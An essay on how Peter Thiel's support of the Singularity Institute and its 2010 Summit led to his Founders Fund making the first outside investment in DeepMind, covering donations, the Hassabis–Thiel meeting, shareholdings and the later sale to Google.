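# Peter Thiel, the 2010 Singularity Summit and the First Investment in DeepMind

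## What Thiel funded at the Singularity Institute

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its first large investment came through Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early backer of Facebook. Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel in August 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a public conference in San Francisco. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which ran the conference, was a small nonprofit that studied how very advanced AI might harm people. Thiel had been giving it money for more than four years.

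A charity that worried about AI may therefore have helped to launch one of the companies that now lead the field. How much Thiel's own donations contributed to this depends on what they paid for. There is good evidence that his money helped to keep SIAI going, but much less evidence for the common claim that he "funded the conference" in 2010.

### The institute and its conference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded SIAI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Singularity in its name is a supposed point at which machines smarter than people improve themselves and technical change becomes very fast. SIAI at first aimed to bring this about. On Form 990, the public tax return that US charities file each year, it gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*,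 a chronology that Issa Rice began. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and SIAI's work came to focus on that danger. From 2007 to 2009, the purpose stated on the form still opened with developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.

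SIAI moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. It founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and held the first one at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. It ran the event every year until 2012, then sold it to Singularity University and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Thiel spoke at the Summit in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011, but not in 2010.

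### The gifts, year by year

Thiel began giving to SIAI by matching other people's donations. Timelines records that he matched up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and that the appeal drew the full amount. He joined the institute's board of advisers in the last week of the drive.

Much of what outsiders know about the next few years comes from Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a study of the tax returns for 2002 to 2009 that he posted on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started. Reinhart had no tie to SIAI and had never donated to it, but the work persuaded him that he should. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a public list of donors, now credits a Brandon Reinhart with $50,050. So his audit was friendly, but it was careful enough to catch an addition error of less than five dollars.

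For 2007 Reinhart reported three large gifts, which made up most of that year's donations: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr. and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel's figure seems to conflict with the usual account of the 2007 appeal, in which he put up $200,000, half of a $400,000 matching fund. The simplest explanation is that the $400,000 was a maximum, and Thiel owed less because other donors gave less than SIAI hoped. On an even split, his $125,000 would mean that the appeal drew $250,000. He may also have paid part of the pledge in a later tax year, and Reinhart warned that his list of large gifts was not exhaustive. However, Zahra and Cartmell gave $198,000 between them, almost exactly the other half of the fund, which counts against the idea that the appeal fell short. If they were Thiel's partners in the match (Reinhart does not say so), they paid nearly all of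 their share, and Thiel probably paid his too, with some of it falling outside the 2007 figure.

The amounts Thiel gave in 2008 and 2009 are less clear. *Machine Intelligence*, a Forbes article by Courtney Boyd Myers (2009), put his donations at "more than $100,000" by October 2009. That is true but low, since the 2006 match and the 2007 gift already came to $225,000. In November 2009, SIAI discovered that a contractor had been stealing from it. It reported a loss of $118,803 for the year, nearly as much as Thiel's 2007 gift. Reinhart estimated that its remaining funds would not cover a year of spending.

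The best figure for Thiel's funding around the time of the DeepMind meeting comes from GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In February 2011 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed SIAI staff, who estimated that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Amy Willey, SIAI's chief operating officer, later wrote to Karnofsky that gross receipts were $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. By the staff's estimate, Thiel was supplying between a third and a half of SIAI's income, and his gift equalled half of its yearly expenses of about $500,000.

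In December 2010, MIRI (2010) announced on its blog that two new backers would match contributions up to $125,000 until 20 January. They were Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software company.

MIRI now credits the Thiel Foundation, Thiel's private grant-making body, with a total of $1,627,000, and Timelines says the support continued until 2015. The three dated sums (the 2006 match, the 2007 gift and the $250,000 from around 2010) add up to $475,000. If the total counts only gifts, about $1.15 million came from other gifts, and at least part of that probably came after Thiel had met the founders of DeepMind. But the total may also include matching funds that the gifts attracted. MIRI counts such funds for recent donors, but does not explain whether it does so for past donors, among whom it lists Thiel. It also does not explain whether the foundation's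 total includes Thiel's personal gifts.

### Who paid for the Summit in 2010

Donors almost certainly subsidised the early Summits. Tyler Emerson, then SIAI's executive director, offered seats at $50 in a mailing-list announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), and pointed out that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. Reinhart put the cost of that Summit at $101,577, so SIAI would have had to sell about 2,000 tickets to cover it. (Reinhart also wrote that the Summit was free until 2008, but this conflicts with Emerson's price and with Reinhart's own remark that the event first earned income in 2007.) Thiel's gift for 2007 therefore went to an institute that was probably losing money on its conference.

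The finances looked different by 2010, as SIAI had begun to take sponsors in 2008 and had raised its prices. A weekend ticket for the New York Summit of October 2009 cost $498, and Myers reported an audience of more than 800. If only half of them had paid full price, tickets would have brought in about $200,000. For the August 2010 Summit, SIAI booked a 1,100-seat ballroom at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), which advertised the event.

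Reinhart wrote that the 2010 Summit made a surplus, and the staff whom Karnofsky interviewed called the Summit "(slightly) revenue-positive". Both statements deserve some caution, because Reinhart did not yet have the 2010 tax return and had described the event as nearly breaking even in his first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011). A surplus would not rule out a contribution from Thiel, since sponsorship counts as Summit revenue, as ticket sales do, and could account for the surplus. SIAI's payment records also mixed donations with payments for the Summit. Its media director, Michael Anissimov, commented under Reinhart's draft that he had gone through thousands of PayPal entries to separate them.

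There is no sign that Thiel paid for the event itself. In its press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), SIAI presented itself as the host and mentioned neither Thiel nor any sponsor. It promoted a programme on neuroscience and the enhancement of human intelligence, with Kurzweil and the magician James Randi as the star speakers, and did not name Hassabis or Legg. The staff who told Karnofsky about the $250,000 described it as part of SIAI's general income and did not connect it with the Summit. Reinhart, who discussed the Summit's fees and sponsorships at some length, did not name Thiel as a sponsor either.

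These accounts therefore don't document any sponsorship payment from Thiel for the 2010 Summit. Two relevant tax returns for that year are public. MIRI posts SIAI's Form 990 under *Transparency and Financials*, and the news organisation ProPublica posts the Thiel Foundation's return under *The Thiel Foundation*. Private foundations must list their grants, so a Summit grant from the foundation should appear in its return, but a payment from Thiel's personal account would not.

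Thiel did help to pay for the Summit in a looser sense, because general donations covered the salaries of its organisers. They included Willey, the institute's chief operating officer and executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012. This makes Thiel a major donor to the organisation behind the conference, which is a weaker claim than the usual one. People were already describing his role inaccurately at the time. The technology news site Xconomy wrongly stated in its listing *The Singularity Summit* (2010) that Kurzweil and Thiel had founded the institute in 2006. They had helped to found the Summit that year, when Yudkowsky's institute was already six years old.

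### What Thiel wanted

Thiel's talk at the 2009 Summit gives some idea of why a venture capitalist would support the institute. According to Myers, Thiel called the Singularity the most important economic, political and technological question that people have to answer. He then applied this to the financial crisis. All credit is a claim on the future, because a bank lends when it expects, based on past growth, that the borrower will have more later. A severe credit crisis means that lenders were wrong about future growth. Thiel therefore argued that the trouble of 2009 was a crisis of technology, not an economic or housing recession.

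By this argument, the danger is a Singularity that comes too slowly or never comes, leaving society with debts it expected growth to pay. Yudkowsky feared that a machine would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. Myers covered the talk in only two short paragraphs and may have left out anything Thiel said about that danger, but the economic argument she reported is for reaching the Singularity quickly.

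Thiel's other philanthropy in these years fits that reading. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to anti-aging research, and in 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which aimed to set up self-governing communities at sea. SIAI was one of several long shots where he thought a little money might lead to a breakthrough, and at that point it was not the most expensive. Late in 2010 the Thiel Foundation introduced eight such nonprofits, including SIAI, to prospective donors at a fundraising event called Breakthrough Philanthropy. The event took place some months after the Summit, so it played no part in bringing Thiel and the DeepMind founders together.

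SIAI's staff told Karnofsky that their mission was to see a friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. Thiel and the institute could work together because this mission could be supported both by people who mainly wanted the Singularity soon and by those who mainly wanted it safe. The difference showed in the staff's approach to publishing. They held back from work of general use for building AGI because it might be dangerous and might work against their mission. Thiel, who provided a third or more of their budget, had argued from their own stage that technology was advancing too little, and he later broke with them.

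### GiveWell's doubts

Karnofsky was looking at SIAI in the same months and took a different view of its value to a donor. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from that June, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity to do good with a donation. He planned to attend the August Summit to learn more.

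In the comments that followed, supporters of SIAI argued that if human survival is at stake, even a small reduction in the risk outweighs anything an ordinary charity can do. Karnofsky largely accepted the stakes, but objected that nobody had given him grounds for any particular probability that SIAI would succeed. Donating anyway, he argued, would mean falling for what philosophers call Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger with a wild story gets your money only because the promised payoff is so large. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that a person can be unable to state a probability and still be sure that it is above some low floor, and that a lifetime of effective donations might well cut the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. Karnofsky answered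 that he could not comfortably name any floor for SIAI's chance of success, but this was a judgement about one institute and did not refute Beckstead's general point.

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky said that many impressive people had loose ties to SIAI, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as probably their two biggest endorsers. Karnofsky replied that he already knew about Thiel, but that a conversation with Tallinn might influence him. He added that if SIAI's people had the rare insight their mission called for, they should be able to show it in a form outsiders could check, such as patents, strong publications or products that sold. The staff answered that they were already pushing to publish in academic journals. They were less sure about patents and products because they saw danger in spreading knowledge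 about AGI. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation software as harmless places to start.

SIAI's staff said that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a serious project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky therefore wondered whether to tell existing donors that SIAI was, in stock market terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

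## How Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel in August 2010

Karnofsky planned to go to the August Summit to learn more about SIAI as a charity. Demis Hassabis wanted to use the event to raise money for a new company, and he later said he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel.

### The founders before the Summit

Hassabis was 34 and on his third career. At 13 he had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and as a teenager he programmed Theme Park, a video game that sold 15 million copies, according to the journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843. After studying computer science at Cambridge he founded a games studio, Elixir. Its main project was a political simulation so ambitious that the studio had to cut it down before release. He closed Elixir in 2005 and began a PhD in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where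 he found that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. This suggested that remembering and imagining are connected. (In 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the findings of his PhD.)

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, worked on the theory of machine intelligence. He and Hassabis met at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where both were postdoctoral researchers. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, knew Hassabis through family.

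Hassabis ran DeepMind until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from him. Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. He and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Legg was the founder with a public record on the dangers of AGI. On Halloween 2009 he lectured on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, wrote up the last of the 43 slides, on which Legg listed three things he assumed would be true by the early 2020s:

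- Desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations a second.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and reproduce deep belief networks, a kind of many-layered neural network.
- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like designs for AGI. Some would get promising results, which would give them access to supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktops. Wood warned that an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent when moved to such a machine, with unpredictable results. Legg expected that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI, meaning a way to make such a system safe however intelligent it became.

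Legg had some evidence for these dates. A program called MC-AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and games such as Pac-Man without being given good strategies for any of them. He had also asked several researchers whether they would understand the brain's reward learning before 2020, and they typically expected to understand it well before then. Specialists' forecasts about their own field are weak evidence, but they show that Legg had a definite timetable and had tried to check it.

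Wood considered two responses. Researchers could move from AGI to Friendly AI, which he thought very hard to arrange because they work independently in many countries. Or people could hope that AGI would take longer, which he called reckless. Legg shared SIAI's fear well before he spoke at its conference, but he had little faith in its strategy. In a blog post that year, he wrote that SIAI, as far as he could tell from outside, trusted only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought this approach would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, and once a team made serious progress, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

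Hassabis sounded much less worried. He told The Independent, for its feature on the 2010 Summit, *Revenge of the nerds*, that he was interested in the Singularity but not a "singularitarian", and that the idea struck him as "a bit Californian". He expected amazing breakthroughs by 2020, but he thought anything dangerous or sentient was so far away that researchers would have to do much more work before they could even analyse the dangers properly.

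This fits badly with a later New York Times article, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which said that all three founders wholeheartedly believed in 2010 that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. That is a fair description of Legg, but Hassabis said at the time that the danger was remote. He may have played down his fears for a newspaper, or he may have developed them later.

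### The programme and the talks

The 2010 Summit focused on neuroscience and enhancement, which was a change for SIAI. Its president, Michael Vassar, called this "the other route to the Singularity" in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco*. Joe Tsien was to talk about the smarter rats and mice he had created, and Irene Pepperberg about animal intelligence, which she had studied in grey parrots. A neuroscientist who wanted to build AGI suited both this theme and the Summit's usual one.

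Hassabis called his talk "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". According to Hodson, who gives the most detailed description of it, Hassabis began nervously and stalled just before he said "AGI". He then argued that researchers had so far approached the problem from two directions, and that both were wrong.

In symbolic AI, people try to write down all the rules that a thinking system would need. This approach had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s but had not produced the hoped-for results, and Hassabis thought the mind's structure was too subtle to describe this way. Another approach was to copy the brain's physical network in digital form. Hassabis compared the scale of that job to mapping every star in the universe, and he thought that even if it were feasible, it would focus on the wrong level. Somebody who wanted to know how Microsoft Excel works would learn little by studying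 a computer's transistors.

He proposed a middle way, in which researchers would identify the general methods the brain uses to process information and build them into software, without copying the brain's wiring or the particular rules it applies in a given situation. Brain scanning had begun to make this possible by letting scientists watch the brain at work. For example, he said that recent studies showed the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and that a computer could learn in a similar way.

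Kurzweil told the same conference that people were two decades from fully modelling and simulating the human brain, though he added that they would not do it "mindlessly". Hassabis wanted to reach AGI without first simulating the whole brain. He told The Independent that he was interested in how a mind forms a rich concept such as "city", with its size, crowds and cathedrals, and he hoped that computers would learn and use such concepts by 2020.

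The opening slide had a blue swirl in its lower right corner with the word DeepMind underneath. According to Hodson, this was the first public reference to the company, which Hassabis officially founded three months later, on 15 November.

Legg's talk was about how to measure intelligence. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate, had published a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They imagined testing an agent, meaning anything that acts and receives rewards, in every environment that a computer could simulate. The agent's score is the sum

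Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

over all environments μ. V(μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. But the definition makes it possible to talk about machine intelligence without using people as the yardstick. It also explains Legg's interest in MC-AIXI, which is a practical approximation of the ideal agent that would get the highest score.

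Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, who is the link to Thiel in most versions of the story.

### What each teller says about the meeting

Hodson wrote that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for what he really needed, one minute with Thiel. Hodson gave no source for this. Hassabis had turned down his interview requests, and most of the 25 people who did talk to Hodson wanted to stay anonymous. Hodson also did not describe the encounter or name anyone who arranged it.

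The lecture may have got Hassabis a meeting with Thiel, but it also laid out the research programme of the company he wanted Thiel to back, so "alibi" is probably too strong a word. Hodson himself noted that DeepMind later concentrated on programs that learn by replaying their experiences, much as Hassabis had described. Hassabis was also open about his plans, telling The Independent that he wanted to create a laboratory where computer scientists and neuroscientists would work together.

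"I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis later told Metz and colleagues, who place the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis saw a chessboard in the living room. He already knew that Thiel loved chess and had planned to use the game as his "unique hook".

According to Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), a summary of the Times's reporting, Hassabis told Thiel that the best players understand the particular strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value. Chess players conventionally count each as worth three pawns. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move but never leaves squares of its own colour, while a knight moves only a short distance but can jump over other pieces and reach every square. Which is better depends on the position, so an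 apparently even trade can decide a game. Chess was a good subject to raise with Thiel, a keen player, because it had nothing to do with money and Hassabis, a former prodigy, could discuss it with authority.

In this account, Thiel was impressed enough to agree to a meeting the next day. Business Insider India also quoted a 2017 talk in which Hassabis recalled his first pitch to Thiel. In the quoted passage, Hassabis did not mention the chess conversation or anyone who had introduced them.

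Metz and colleagues wrote that "Mr. Yudkowsky introduced Mr. Hassabis to Mr. Thiel." Metz also wrote in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010 and had helped the company get started. Since Metz worked on both articles, the second adds little independent support to the first.

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), adds an earlier introduction. According to the *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel. This is plausible because Legg had followed SIAI's work closely enough to criticise it, whereas Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", as Mallaby writes in a line quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*.

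Hassabis is the only participant any of these writers quotes about the meeting, though Legg, Yudkowsky and Thiel also appear in the story. Mallaby also interviewed Hassabis, so his account and the Times's may both rely largely on what Hassabis remembered more than a decade later.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

In every account, Hassabis was looking for money in 2010 and got it from Thiel. Hodson and Mallaby's reviewer both connect this with the Summit, and Hodson and Hassabis agree that Hassabis targeted Thiel for about a year. The chess story and the introduction are also compatible, since Yudkowsky could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel at the party, and Hassabis could then have used chess to keep Thiel's attention.

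Nobody contradicts the claim that Yudkowsky made the introduction, but accounts differ on whom he introduced (Hassabis alone, Hassabis and Legg, or "the founders") and how much Legg was involved. Legg deserves more credit than he usually gets. If the Millicosm reviewer has summarised Mallaby correctly, Hassabis met Yudkowsky only through Legg, who also took Hassabis to the Summit.

The order of events is harder to settle, because Metz and colleagues give the year of the party but not the day. The writer of The Independent's feature attended a reception to mark the start of the Summit, in an apartment that Thiel had lent for the evening, and then described the talks "over the following two days". That puts the reception on the evening of 13 August. The apartment was near Marina Boulevard, not far from the Golden Gate Bridge. Metz and colleagues write that Thiel's living room looked out on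 the Palace of Fine Arts, which is in the same part of the city. Several of the Summit's speakers were at the reception, so Hassabis would have had good reason to be there too.

If this was the party with the chessboard, Hassabis met Thiel before the conference opened and made his pitch on 14 August, its first day. In that case, the lecture could have helped him mainly by putting him on the list of speakers. But the accounts may describe different parties. The Independent called the place an apartment, while Metz and colleagues called it a town house. The Independent's writer did not mention Thiel or Hassabis among the guests, and Thiel may have lent out his home without attending. He could also have given a separate party during or after the Summit. The opening reception still seems the more likely setting, because it is the only gathering at one of Thiel's homes that appears in a source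 from the time.

The accounts also disagree about whether Suleyman was with Hassabis and Legg. Business Insider India wrote that Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and both his co-founders the following day. In the Millicosm review, only Hassabis and Legg go to America to look for money. Either writer could have been careless, by listing all three founders out of habit or by leaving one out of a short summary. Metz and colleagues wrote only that "his group" made the pitch, which could mean two people or three. The programme gives a reason for Hassabis and Legg to be in San Francisco that weekend but does not show whether Suleyman came with them.

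## What Thiel invested and why

When Hassabis pitched to Thiel in August 2010, he did not yet have a company to sell shares in. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, from the UK's official register, Companies House, shows that the business began on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, apparently a ready-made shell company. It took the name DeepMind on 15 November, the official founding date. Companies House registered Hassabis's appointment as a director on 8 December. The company issued shares to its first outside investors on 25 February 2011, according to Companies House, more than six months after the Summit.

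### The amount and the investor

DeepMind raised £2 million in this round, and Hodson wrote that £1.4 million of it came from Thiel. The New York Times put Thiel's investment at about $2.25 million, and Business Insider India repeated that figure. The two amounts are almost certainly the same investment, since a pound was worth about $1.61 in late February 2011. SignHouse's *DeepMind Revenue and Growth Statistics* (2024) lists the whole round as $3.29 million, raised on 23 February 2011. SignHouse is a commercial site and a weak source, but its total converts to £2.04 million and its date is only two days off.

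The shareholder of record was Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Thiel had co-founded, though most accounts say that Thiel invested. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists the main holdings at the time of the sale to Google, based on an annual return at Companies House. The percentages below are calculated from its share counts, and the values assume a price of $600 million.

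| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| All shareholders | 16,406,358 | 100% | $600 million |

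Pulse also wrote that Founders Fund owned more shares than "all three" founders. The fund owned more than each founder separately, but fewer than the roughly 5.04 million shares the three owned together.

The fund's original stake was larger, because DeepMind later issued more shares. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Thiel paid "two million bucks" for 50 percent of the company. That percentage is probably too high for Founders Fund alone. If the fund bought all its shares in the first round for £1.4 million, it paid about 31 pence each, and the round's full £2 million bought about 6.4 million shares. With the founders' 5.04 million, there were about 11.5 million shares, of which Founders Fund had 39%. The first-round investors together had 56%, so Mallaby may have been thinking of the whole round. At 31 pence a share, DeepMind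 was worth about £3.6 million, including the new money. These estimates assume that the founders' holdings did not change before the sale and that nobody else owned shares in 2011.

Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, joined DeepMind's board, and the register received notice of his appointment on 11 April 2011. A DeepMind spokesperson said in the Pulse article that the founders "always held a board majority". For 2011, this is hard to reconcile with the register. Suleyman was company secretary at first, and the register did not receive notice that he and Legg had become directors until 27 January 2012. Unless the company filed those forms very late, Hassabis was the only founder on the board for most of Nosek's first year and could have had a majority only through extra votes.

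### The objection to London

In a 2017 talk at Google Campus in London, Hassabis recalled that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting", but had never put money into a company outside the United States, and perhaps not outside the West Coast. Hassabis said Thiel thought that nobody could build a big technology company anywhere but Silicon Valley, and wanted DeepMind to move there. "Eventually we convinced him that there were good reasons to be in London," he said.

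Thiel could have said yes immediately and still argued at length about London if he agreed in principle and then discussed the location during the six months before the company issued the shares. But this account is one man's recollection, seven years later, of a negotiation he won, and Thiel may remember his first answer as more conditional.

Hassabis has since explained why he wanted to stay. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* that he said Britain had "incredible talent that was being overlooked in the U.S." and that he expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. He also admitted to being "a bit of an underdog" who wanted to show that London could do it. The argument about talent could have moved an investor, since a company with few rivals for good researchers can hire them more cheaply. But Hassabis was speaking after 16 years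 of success, and he did not say he had used these arguments on Thiel.

According to the *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography in the newsletter AI Book Review, Thiel put the objection more colourfully, comparing investing in AI in the UK to investing in Cambodia. The review paraphrases the remark without dating it, in a passage about the 2014 sale to Google. The remark fits much better with the doubts that Hassabis remembered from 2010, when Thiel was deciding whether to invest in Britain at all. It is reasonable evidence that Thiel thought Britain an odd place for such a company, but the reviewer's words should not be quoted as Thiel's.

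### Thiel's conviction or Nosek's

In a podcast interview, Mallaby gave Nosek the leading role in the investment. According to Shortform's summary of the interview, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Nosek championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end and saw the company's London base as a further risk. Most venture firms turn down a deal if even a few partners object. Thiel believed the best returns come from unlikely bets, which committees tend to reject, so he let his partners follow their own convictions. Nosek kept supporting the investment through disagreements inside the firm and flew to London for board meetings.

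Hassabis remembered Thiel himself making the decision, and Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, also described Thiel as the investor. Most likely, Thiel heard the pitch and liked it, and Nosek then argued for the investment within Founders Fund and looked after it. Nosek's seat on the board supports this account of his role, but doesn't show who made the original decision. Shortform's summary is only a rough guide to what Mallaby said, since it misspells Nosek's name throughout.

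The freedom Thiel gave his partners explains how the firm came to invest despite its doubts, but not what attracted Thiel. Hodson argued that Thiel believed in AGI "with even greater fervour than Hassabis", citing Thiel's 2009 Summit talk. An investor who feared that the Singularity would come too slowly had a reason to fund AGI research whatever other investors thought of it. The *Book Review* on LessWrong draws a different motive from Mallaby's biography, that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was clearly contrarian. To a contrarian, others' low opinion of AI made the investment more attractive because it kept the price down.

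In 2010, either motive was a reason to invest in DeepMind. As other investors became interested in AI, a contrarian would have had less and less reason to invest, but somebody who wanted AGI soon would still have had one.

### Later investors and Thiel's refusal

DeepMind issued more shares on 28 December 2011, 31 January 2012 and 24 February 2012, probably in its second round. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder and SIAI donor, became a director at about this time. In the online discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a commenter who is evidently Tallinn wrote that he had stayed out of the first round, but that his investment fund had joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was correcting the claim, which people sometimes make, that he was one of the original backers. Both endorsers whom SIAI's staff had named to Karnofsky therefore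 later financed DeepMind.

Elon Musk became an investor through his connection to Thiel. The two had co-founded PayPal, and Founders Fund had backed Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Mallaby said that Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel funded them both. In Mallaby's telling, Musk called his own work the most important project in science, because settlers on Mars would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to do AI too. He came to own about 3% of DeepMind through a trust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, held a much smaller stake.

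According to the LessWrong review, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understood the first reason but found the second "bizarre" for 2012. It is less strange for a specialist investor who makes money by being early, because an idea can become too popular for that strategy while it is still obscure to the public. That autumn, a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began to compete for people who could build such systems.

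At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby gave a plainer reason. His interviewer suggested that Thiel's partners had come to think DeepMind was not a great idea and had stopped investing. Mallaby agreed, and explained their view with the question "where's the product?" The partners could have objected to both the high price and the lack of a product, so the accounts may describe the same discussion. They are hard to reconcile with the description of a firm where a determined partner could go ahead alone. Perhaps that freedom covered a first investment of $2 million but not the much larger sums DeepMind needed later.

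The refusal suggests that the contrarian motive was stronger, or at least that Thiel's belief in AGI did not override his judgment of what a share was worth. It is not conclusive evidence, because Founders Fund managed other people's money and Thiel may have felt he couldn't spend it on a cause.

### The sale to Google

Writers disagree about whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson wrote that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. The LessWrong reviewer, following Mallaby, wrote that growing money problems led to the sale and that Hassabis resented the time he spent raising funds. Both could be right if DeepMind could pay its staff for the moment but not buy the computing power its plans required.

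Google, Musk and Facebook all showed interest in buying DeepMind. Musk may have prompted Google's bid by boasting about his DeepMind shares to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Musk then tried to buy the company himself, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk did not have enough computers. Facebook offered more money than Google. Hassabis had dinner with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and tested his enthusiasm for AI by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as excited about those, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see how much more AI mattered. Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, as Thiel had. Google dropped this demand and also accepted conditions on safety.

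Google did not disclose what it paid for DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives $600 million, Mallaby gives £400 million ($658 million), and the AI Book Review newsletter gives $500 million. Some reports gave figures as low as $400 million, possibly because someone mistook pounds for dollars.

Hodson wrote that "Thiel and other early investors" earned a return of 5,000%. At that rate, £1.4 million would have earned a profit of £70 million, for a total of £71.4 million, or about $117 million at the exchange rate implied by Mallaby's two figures. But Hodson's percentage is for a group, and Founders Fund seems to have done better. Its 27.4% of the company was worth $164 million at a price of $600 million, or 73 times the original $2.25 million. Even at $500 million, it would have received $137 million, or 61 times its investment.

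The gap may exist because Hodson's group included people who bought in later rounds at higher prices, or because Founders Fund bought more shares before Thiel lost interest. Founders Fund would have had to invest about $3.2 million in all to earn only 5,000% on a payout of $164 million. Neither figure is what Thiel personally made. A venture capital fund pays most of its profits to the investors whose money it manages, so his share depended on how much of that money was his own.

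## Did the Summit make DeepMind possible?

Critics of SIAI think it helped start the very race to build AGI that it feared. A sceptic can answer that Hassabis had already picked Thiel as his investor and would have reached him without the Summit. A third view is that the early money did good because it went to founders who took the danger seriously. People who hold this view can still agree that SIAI was responsible for the meeting, so the argument is partly about what caused what and partly about whether DeepMind made the world safer.

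### The charity's part in the race

Few investors in 2010 would have considered a company that said it aimed to build AGI, but SIAI had spent years gathering people who took the idea seriously. Thiel donated to SIAI, Legg and Hassabis were speaking at its Summit, and Yudkowsky could introduce them. Without SIAI, the founders would have had no talk to give and nobody at the institute to vouch for them. The effects went beyond DeepMind, since Musk came to the company through Thiel and later helped found OpenAI as a rival.

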